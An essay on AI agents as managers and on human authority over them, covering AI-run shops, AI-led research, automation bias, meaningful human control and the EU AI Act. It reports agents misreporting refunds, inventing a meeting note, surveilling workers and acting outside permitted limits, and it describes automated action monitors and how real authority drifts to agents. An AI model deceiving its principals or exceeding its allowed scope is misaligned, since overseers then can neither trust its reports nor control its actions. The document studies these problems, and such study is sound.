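Suppose a careful repair costs him €300 in time and parts and leaves a 90% chance that the heater will last until the end of January. A quick repair costs him €100 and leaves a 50% chance. For a flat fee of €900, he makes €600 by being careful and €800 by being quick, so if he cares only about money he will be quick. The AI agent could instead offer €360 on completion and another €600 if the heater is still working at the end of January. His expected profit is then

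careful: 360 + 0.9 × 600 − 300 = €600

quick: 360 + 0.5 × 600 − 100 = €560

The careful repair is now the better choice. Its expected bill is still €900, and the chance of a working heater rises from 50% to 90%.

The new contract moves risk to the contractor. Even if he works carefully, one time in ten he will make only €60, so he may want a higher price. He may also neglect whatever the bonus doesn't measure. For example, a heater set to burn too much fuel will still be running at the end of January. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for one measurable task can do harm when the job includes other tasks that are hard to measure.

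More information can reduce the need for a bonus. The AI agent can't watch the contractor in person, but it can ask for a photograph of the new part and check the temperature log every minute, which few human managers would have the patience to do.

The grower has the same problem with the AI agent. She can't see everything it does, and its reports may be wrong. A bonus helps only if the agent's training or instructions make it respond to one. Its developer can test copies of it and retrain it, which no employer can do with a contractor. But training that rewards the agent for a good temperature log has the same weakness as the contractor's bonus, since the agent could learn to neglect whatever isn't recorded in the log.

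### Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The models had to order stock by email, set prices and track deliveries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model sold nothing in its worst run. In one run, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

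A harder version lasts for a simulated year, in which Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It also told customers that it had sent refunds when it had not. A simulation can repeat the same conditions many times, which gives something like Shepherd's success rate. But its suppliers and customers are programs too, so it is a weak test of managing people.

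Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in a San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent's instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to have people restock the fridge. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler.

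Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave employees a 25% discount, though one customer estimated that they made up 99% of its customers. When that customer pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Information about its mistakes reached Claudius in time to be useful but seldom had a lasting effect on what it did.

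Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also directly tested one agent managing another by giving Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.

The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which gave up the item's full price. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In one message, the manager reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

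Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of this manager. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss one bad deal in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

A procedure helped more. Anthropic's staff told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, and its offers became more realistic. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and customers grew tired of asking for discounts.

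People also did much of the correcting. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve every purchase. One employee stopped the two agents from signing a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids. Another had to tell Claudius it couldn't hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new AI manager, Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir, a staff member, had won the post. The project's overseers had to step in and install Seymour Cash, as they had already planned.

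In 2026 Andon Labs let an agent called Luna run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with human staff. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. According to Blooloop, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs on guaranteed pay. An agent at the company's café hired a barista in much the same way.

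Luna, an AI agent that runs a store, comes closest to managing in the full sense, because its staff are people who can refuse an instruction or resign. The published evidence about how well it manages them is thin. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions one mistake in its title. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna made false statements about the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. That summary was AI-generated, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna has shown that an agent can recruit staff and spend a budget, but has not yet shown that it can do these things well.

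### Whether an agent can manage itself

Claudius kept notes because a month of conversations was too long for the model to process at once. In the second phase, it could also set itself reminders. An agent that uses such tools to change its own later behaviour seems to be managing itself.

In papers such as *Two Kinds of Agency* (2009), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of control that people have over their own attitudes. We exercise evaluative control by settling a question. If the grower concludes from a cold radiator that the heater is broken, she thereby believes it is, and she will change her mind if she finds that someone has switched it off. Managerial control is the kind we have over furniture. We think about how we would like a thing to be and then act on it to make it so.

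People can treat their own attitudes in this second way too. Suppose someone offers the grower €1,000 to believe that the heater is broken while she can see it running. She can't simply decide to believe it, because the money has no bearing on whether the heater works. But she could manage her belief by breaking the heater, since she would then believe it was broken.

An agent can use its notes to exercise something like evaluative or managerial control. If the greenhouse agent changes "Northern is reliable" to "Northern is unreliable" after two failed repairs, it is revising its answer to a question to fit the evidence. This resembles evaluative control, though the agent has that kind of control only if the answer guides it as a belief would. If the agent writes "Always get two quotations before paying", it is arranging its own future behaviour, which resembles managerial control.

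Strictly, management needs someone else to manage. But a later run of the program may have only an earlier run's notes to go on, like a night shift relying on the day shift's log, and it can ignore them. So we can reasonably say that an agent manages itself if its instructions to itself change what it does, and if it checks whether they worked and revises them if they didn't. By this standard, Claudius's announcement about discount codes was not self-management.

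A stranger case began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation with an employee who didn't exist. The next day it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, at which someone supposedly explained that it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after giving this explanation. The false note may have helped to restore normal behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't know why the episode ended. An agent that can't distinguish between using a note to record what happened and using it to restore normal behaviour could become steadier and less accurate at the same time.

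### Who leads AI research

AI companies are also giving agents a growing share of the research that produces new AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, at which the AI needs only a general instruction to do most of the work itself, under human supervision. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

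In ordinary speech, the person who leads a project decides what it is for. At AL4, a person still sets the task and oversees the work. By the AL4 definition, a contractor who mends the heater after a one-line email from the grower "leads" the repair. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the same figure but uses "drives", which makes Claude's role sound even larger than "leads" does. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

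Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. Outsiders therefore have to trust both the records and the models. Mint puts the starting point at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. Either way, the figure rose steeply by August, and only a very large error in the ratings could explain the whole rise.

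The same announcement shows how much of the monitoring machines now do. In August about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Beer would have recognised this as a way of reducing the variety that managers face. But people may never hear of a problem that the filters miss.

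OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, describes a similar division of work. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. In mid-August, the company's agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day a person worked. They still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

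OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the kind of work it served and found that high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens. That share may understate the agents' part in planning. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code and then one sentence recommending that the team drop the project. If the researchers usually followed such recommendations, agents would have a large part in planning even though it accounted for few of their tokens. To detect this, OpenAI would have to count how often people adopted an agent's recommendation when they would otherwise have chosen differently.

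*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that depend less on opinions about who is leading. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, including computers, rather than to people. This share should rise as machines replace staff, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips to train larger models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, and its assessment appeared in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this figure was also very uncertain. Staff told METR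 that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through AI's fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more.

METR measured speed, which doesn't settle who is leading, since better tools would speed up a laboratory even if people made every decision. On that question, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

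An internal study Anthropic published in October suggests that its staff are becoming managers. By August, the agents that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. The Russian news site iXBT (2026) reports that reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week in some teams, so people who can't read it all have to decide what to leave unchecked.

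### What people still do

The shops show that agents can set intermediate goals, such as a weekly sales target or a job description for a barista, and allocate means within a budget that someone else has fixed. Agents also monitor other agents at a scale no human staff could match, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors miss.

Agents have done worse at correction than at the other parts of managing they have tried. Claudius returned to discounts it had promised to end, and its AI manager replaced many of them with refunds that cost more. The models in those trials date from 2025, and the later simulations suggest newer ones run a business better. To show that an agent can both replace stock and correct people, someone would have to give several agents and several human managers similar shops, introduce the same problems into each, and publish the results.

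In all these cases, people still do the strategic planning. Andon Labs decided that there should be a shop, and OpenAI's staff choose what to research. The 26% figure is therefore not evidence that Claude chooses Anthropic's research goals. These cases don't prove that machines can't plan strategy, because the companies have not handed that job over to them, just as Anthropic deliberately kept the payment interface from Claudius.

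People are also still responsible for the result. Luna chose the two shop workers, but if their wages don't arrive, they have a claim against Andon Labs. A more capable agent would not change that, because their claim depends on who legally employs them.

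## Who has authority when people and machines decide together

Luna chose the shop's staff, but Andon Labs had the right to overrule the choice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Different people often hold the two, even in firms that use no machines. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

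### Approving what one can't check

Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who looks into the options and proposes one. Since either could be a person or a program, it is simpler to call them the reviewer and the proposer. Each makes an effort to learn what the options are worth. The reviewer succeeds with probability E and the proposer with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. An informed reviewer picks the option she likes best. If only the proposer is informed, she approves his proposal, because it will probably do her some good and a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The proposer therefore decides with probability

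(1 − E)e

Suppose the grower has to approve everything the greenhouse agent buys. She has time to look properly into one purchase in five, and the agent has compared the offers properly in 95% of cases. The agent's share of the decisions is then

(1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 0.76

The grower decides on 20% of the purchases, and the remaining 4% are never made. She has all the formal authority, but the agent has most of the real authority.

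How often the agent chooses something she would not have chosen depends on how far their preferences agree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both prefer the same option. If α is 0.9, the agent's choice differs from hers in 7.6% of cases (0.76 × 0.1). If α is 0.5, it differs in 38%. An agent can therefore have a great deal of real authority and seldom use it against her wishes.

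The better the agent gets, the less reason the grower has to check it. In the model, her gain from extra checking is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.9, this factor is 0.55 if the agent is informed half the time and 0.145 if it is informed 95% of the time. A sensible grower with other things to do will check a good agent less, and real authority will pass to it although nobody decided that it should. A heavy workload has the same effect. If she can look into 20 purchases a day and the agent proposes 100, E is 0.2. If it proposes 1,000, E is 0.02, and the agent decides about 93% of them. She will also check urgent decisions less carefully.

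Aghion and Tirole argue that in human organisations, a boss who is too busy to interfere may get better proposals, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to study the options. A program may search just as thoroughly whether or not anyone overrules it, and if so, leaving it unchecked brings no such gain.

Many real cases are riskier than the model. Its proposer either knows exactly what every option is worth or admits that he knows nothing, whereas a language model can fluently recommend the wrong repair firm. The model also assumes that the proposer's favourite option never does the reviewer serious harm. If some options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until she gets evidence that rules them out, but this works only if she can check the evidence herself. The grower, for example, could refuse any payment that came without the firm's registration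 and a second quotation. She would then seldom pay a fraud, though she still wouldn't know which firm was best.

Real authority is harder to measure than to calculate. Counting how often reviewers overrule proposals can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. If the grower cancels only two purchases in a hundred, she may be approving them unread, or the agent may have learned what she accepts. In the second case, she has a lot of control even though she rarely intervenes.

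### Albania's AI minister

A person or machine can also hold the title of decision-maker while deciding almost nothing. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. According to the Tirana Times (2025), it was to oversee all public procurement contracts, and Rama promised tenders free of corruption. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that Diella's first speech described its role as helping people rather than replacing them.

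A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear and officials had only just drafted the technical specifications, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that it had no ministry, staff or budget of its own. DW describes Diella as an avatar that gives simple answers to users of a government website. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a more recent video about a procurement reform, in which Diella's script described its task as contributing to the change.

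Even Diella's formal authority is doubtful. European Western Balkans (2025) argues that the appointment had no constitutional basis, because Albanian law makes no provision for an AI minister. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* reports that a decree gave Rama responsibility for Diella's "creation and operation".

If officials do let Diella pick the winners of tenders, whoever sets its criteria or runs its software might still hold the real authority. European Western Balkans warns that patronage networks could then operate behind a process that only looks transparent. The worry is plausible, since ABC Color reports that the agency that developed Diella is itself under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders.

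### Whether deciding gives a right to decide

An armed robber decides what happens to the money in a till but has no right to. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz asked what would give someone that right. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. A doctor may have authority over how a patient takes his medicine because he will probably recover faster if he follows her instructions.

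This account doesn't obviously exclude machines. Suppose the grower keeps the greenhouse close to 20 °C on 60 days out of 100 by her own judgement, and on 90 if she follows the planning program. She then has a good reason to follow it, but only on heating, since the program is no better than she is at judging whether to grow seedlings. Raz also held that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well, as when people choose whom to marry. And he thought that a directive must at least present someone's view of how people ought to act. The program's schedule may be useful evidence, like a thermometer reading, rather than an instruction.

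Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test is too easy to pass. If obeying a brilliant financial adviser would make me richer, I have a reason to do as she recommends, but she doesn't gain a right to command me. This seems correct, and it applies to an expert machine as much as to an expert person. On both Raz's view and Darwall's, having the power to settle an outcome doesn't give a person or machine the right to do so. By Raz's test, a manager who is worse than his staff at everything he decides may also lack legitimate authority, even if the company's rules give him formal authority.

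### How often reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Many organisations respond to these worries by having a person review the machine's recommendations. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors even when they can see the whole case.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output critically. Half received six correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it came to about 28 points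 on each. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people who could consult a chatbot with people who worked alone. The 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball, which is five cents. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. In a later experiment, the researchers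 paid for correct answers and gave feedback after each puzzle, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

A reviewer can also approve a series of decisions that each look reasonable but are wrong as a whole. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The preferred applicants were qualified, so a reviewer could have detected the bias only by comparing many recommendations.

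These were short tasks with invented cases, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. Reviewers in real jobs may take more care because the consequences are real, or less because a person who hasn't seen a mistake for a month tends to stop looking for one.

A reviewer can also reject good recommendations. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. She stops 10 mistakes but rejects about 48 good recommendations. This may be worthwhile if she only looks again at what she rejects, but if she replaces each rejected recommendation with a worse one of her own, the organisation would do better without her.

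A reviewer who stops doing the work herself may also lose the skill to judge it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

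### What the power to stop is worth

Even a reviewer who notices a mistake may only be able to stop the machine. An off switch gives her only two states to choose from, which is very little control by Dennett's definition. She can use it to stop the greenhouse agent from booking Northern, but not to make it book the rival.

The value of the grower's off switch depends on what happens when she uses it. Suppose the heater fails during a frost, and the agent proposes to replace it for €4,000. The grower would prefer a €900 repair, but if she stops the agent tonight, she will have no time to find anyone herself and will lose seedlings worth €5,000, so she approves the replacement. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the same problem in votes on public spending, where an official chooses the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. The worse the result of a rejection is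 for the voters, the further the proposal can be from what they want and still pass. If the grower raised hardy plants that could survive a week of cold, she could keep refusing until the agent proposed the repair.

Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can reverse the decision later at a cost. If cancelling a booking costs the grower €200, she will put up with any mistake that costs her less. She keeps control over the important matters and leaves the small ones to the agent, which may be what she wants.

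A person's power to stop a machine can influence its behaviour before she uses that power. An employee who could lose his job thinks about what his boss would object to, and a machine may do something similar if its training or instructions make it take the person's objections into account. Only then does being able to stop the machine give her some control over what it proposes.

She also has to learn of the problem in time, and stopping has to be safe. Cutting the power to a drone in flight makes it fall, so a useful stop command would make it land.

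In 2026, AI agents at more than one company acted outside the scope their developers had permitted. The developers had formal authority over the agents throughout and had used it to set limits. A limit restrains an agent only if the agent responds to it or something else, such as a locked account, enforces it. Otherwise, the developers have formal authority but not real authority. Stopping the agent afterwards lets its developers control what it does next but can't undo what it has already done.

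### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments have asked for "meaningful human control", the principle that people, not computers, should ultimately control decisions to use lethal force and answer for them. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of it on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might press a button whenever a light comes on without knowing what the light means.

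They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, according to which you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Like Shepherd's success rate, the condition concerns what would happen in other circumstances. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that had spared every civilian so far might be responding to something that was only correlated with being a civilian.

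The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, an operator who can do nothing during an emergency may be responsible for having failed to check the system beforehand, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

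Neither condition requires that someone can intervene while the system is running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon could in principle select a target by itself and still be under meaningful human control, if commanders had understood it and confined it to suitable operations. They doubt that commanders today have the training to do this.

The account leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A commander might knowingly use an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is then under meaningful human control, because it serves her bad reasons and she is plainly to blame. But for a self-driving car, they say the relevant reasons are those in the traffic rules, and that a driver's eccentric reading of the rules may not count. They acknowledge that two people could agree on everything a car does and still disagree about whether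 it meets the tracking condition. Engineers can test a system against the condition only after someone has decided whose reasons the system should serve.

### A supervised car and the greenhouse agent

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to supervise the car, was looking at her phone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

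The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason not to hit a pedestrian, wherever she crossed, and the system did not respond to that reason. Testers could have discovered this beforehand by varying where pedestrians crossed on a test track.

It is less clear whether the car met the tracing condition. The operator knew that others would hold her responsible for watching the road, but she may not have known what the software overlooked. Some engineers knew more about the software and may have relied on the operator to catch its mistakes. Unless someone understood both the software's limits and their own responsibility for its mistakes, the car failed this condition too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that one must check whether supervisors are able and motivated to do their part in practice. Few people can watch a car drive itself for hours and stay ready to brake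 within seconds.

The greenhouse agent could fail in the same ways. To test tracking, one could report to it that the heat was making a worker ill, and see whether it lowered the temperature or called the grower. One could also tell it that the cheapest contractor employed children. The agent would have to respond appropriately to many such reports, including ones nobody anticipated when writing its instructions.

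As for tracing, the grower knows that neighbours and workers will blame her if something goes wrong, but she may think the agent checks a contractor's insurance when it doesn't. The developer knows it doesn't, but may assume the grower reads every contract. The developer could tell her that the agent doesn't check insurance. The grower could also make the agent's task easier, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes. If she lets it hire only from a list of five insured firms, it matters much less that it doesn't check insurance.

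### Who answers for the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can know and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted or prevented. It would be unfair to blame them for this, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

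Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that most machines cannot be responsible for what they do. He requires a responsible agent to control its actions, intend them and know what harm they may do. A machine fails the first requirement, he argues, because its designers settled the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it is like a person who has been secretly manipulated. This resembles Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum, but Courtenage allows an exception that suits learning machines. If the design were abstract enough, the machine might have enough freedom to be responsible. By his own requirements, though, it would also have to understand harm.

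A company may be a better candidate for responsibility. Courtenage thinks organisations can be responsible for their decisions because they choose through their human members, even when no single member made the decision. If a developer's procedures allowed an untested agent into use, one can hold the developer responsible without finding an individual who foresaw the result.

Another reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict how it would turn out. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can be responsible for a bite without knowing which child the dog would bite. Likewise, a grower who gives an unfamiliar agent her bank details knows that it might waste the money, though not how. This answers Matthias wherever someone ought to have known that the risk was serious. It doesn't help if everyone took reasonable care and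 something very unlikely happened, but the result may then simply be an accident, of a kind that also happens without learning machines.

The law can also separate compensation from blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a causal connection to the harm, while criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention. A legislature could make the owner of an agent pay for any damage it does, whoever was at fault. This would compensate the victims but leave open the question of who deserves punishment.

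Pressure to find somebody to blame creates the opposite danger, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

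The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. The operator had some control, but the company had more because it chose the software and the working conditions.

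The distinction between formal and real authority suggests a fairer way to divide responsibility. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among lawyers that a parent company or director should be more liable if it oversees fewer activities, because it can then know more about each one. On this view, a person who supervises one car should be responsible for more of what it does than a person who supervises 50 cars at once. Whoever decided that one person could supervise 50 should be responsible for the difference.

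### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

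Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The doctors in Pakistan had trained for this, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority here means at least the formal right to overrule the system. Whether overseers also have real authority will depend on how many cases they must review in an hour. Article 14 sets no limit on that number and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could measure the share they do catch by planting errors among ordinary cases, as the experimenters did.

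These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The greenhouse agent probably would not count as high-risk if it only ran the heating and booked repairs. If the grower also let it choose which applicants to hire, Article 14 would probably apply to that part of its work.

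## The claim that technology develops beyond anyone's control

Laws on human oversight are based on the assumption that people can decide how AI develops and where organisations use it. Many people doubt this and say that ever more powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that society can only adapt. They can accept that a person or a machine controls a greenhouse and still deny that anyone controls the course of technology as a whole.

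### Two kinds of determinism

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and that society follows. Someone could accept only the first part, believing that each invention leads to the next regardless of what people want, but that countries can put the same invention to very different uses.

Causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, doesn't imply technological determinism. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, while France, with much the same technology, still gets most of its electricity from reactors. Even if the state of the world in 1900 fixed both outcomes, they differed because of the two countries' politics, not their technology.

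Nor does technological determinism imply determinism in general, since it could be true in a world where many events happen by chance. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Who got there first may have been a matter of chance, but the state of electrical engineering made it nearly certain that somebody would invent the telephone in those years.

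Arguments about AI often treat one thesis as if it implied the other. One such argument is that because everything has a cause, the future of AI is already fixed, and therefore nobody can steer it. This repeats the fatalist's mistake about the heated room, because even if the future is fixed, laws and protests may be among the causes that fix it.

Others cite "scaling laws", the finding that language models get better at predicting text, by a fairly regular amount, as developers use more data and computing power. These regularities describe how good a model would be if somebody paid to train it, but they don't make anyone pay, just as the fact that 400 watts warm the greenhouse by one degree doesn't turn on the heater.

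Even if nobody can stop AI, it doesn't follow that nobody who builds it has a choice. In Frankfurt's story, Jones acts for his own reasons, although Black would have made him do the same thing if he had decided otherwise. Similarly, a developer who says that a rival would have built the same system may be right, and still have chosen to build it.

People can also leave out the role of human choice without assuming determinism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that some people imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He rejects this view because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. The outcome of a dice roll is random, but, as in fatalism, nothing anyone does affects it.

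Comparisons with physics can also make AI sound unstoppable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The same physics governs a nuclear bomb and a nuclear power station, but the station's operators can slow the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Gao himself called for people to coordinate and slow the race, rather than concluding that they are helpless.

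### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the classic account of technology that runs by itself in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used the word "technique" for any method rationally designed to be as efficient as possible, including bookkeeping and advertising as well as machines. He thought that the choice between methods had become automatic, because once people can measure which method is most efficient, they adopt it, and anyone who refuses loses to those who accept it. He also thought that technique causes its own growth, because each solution creates problems that require more technique, and thousands of people make small improvements without any overall plan.

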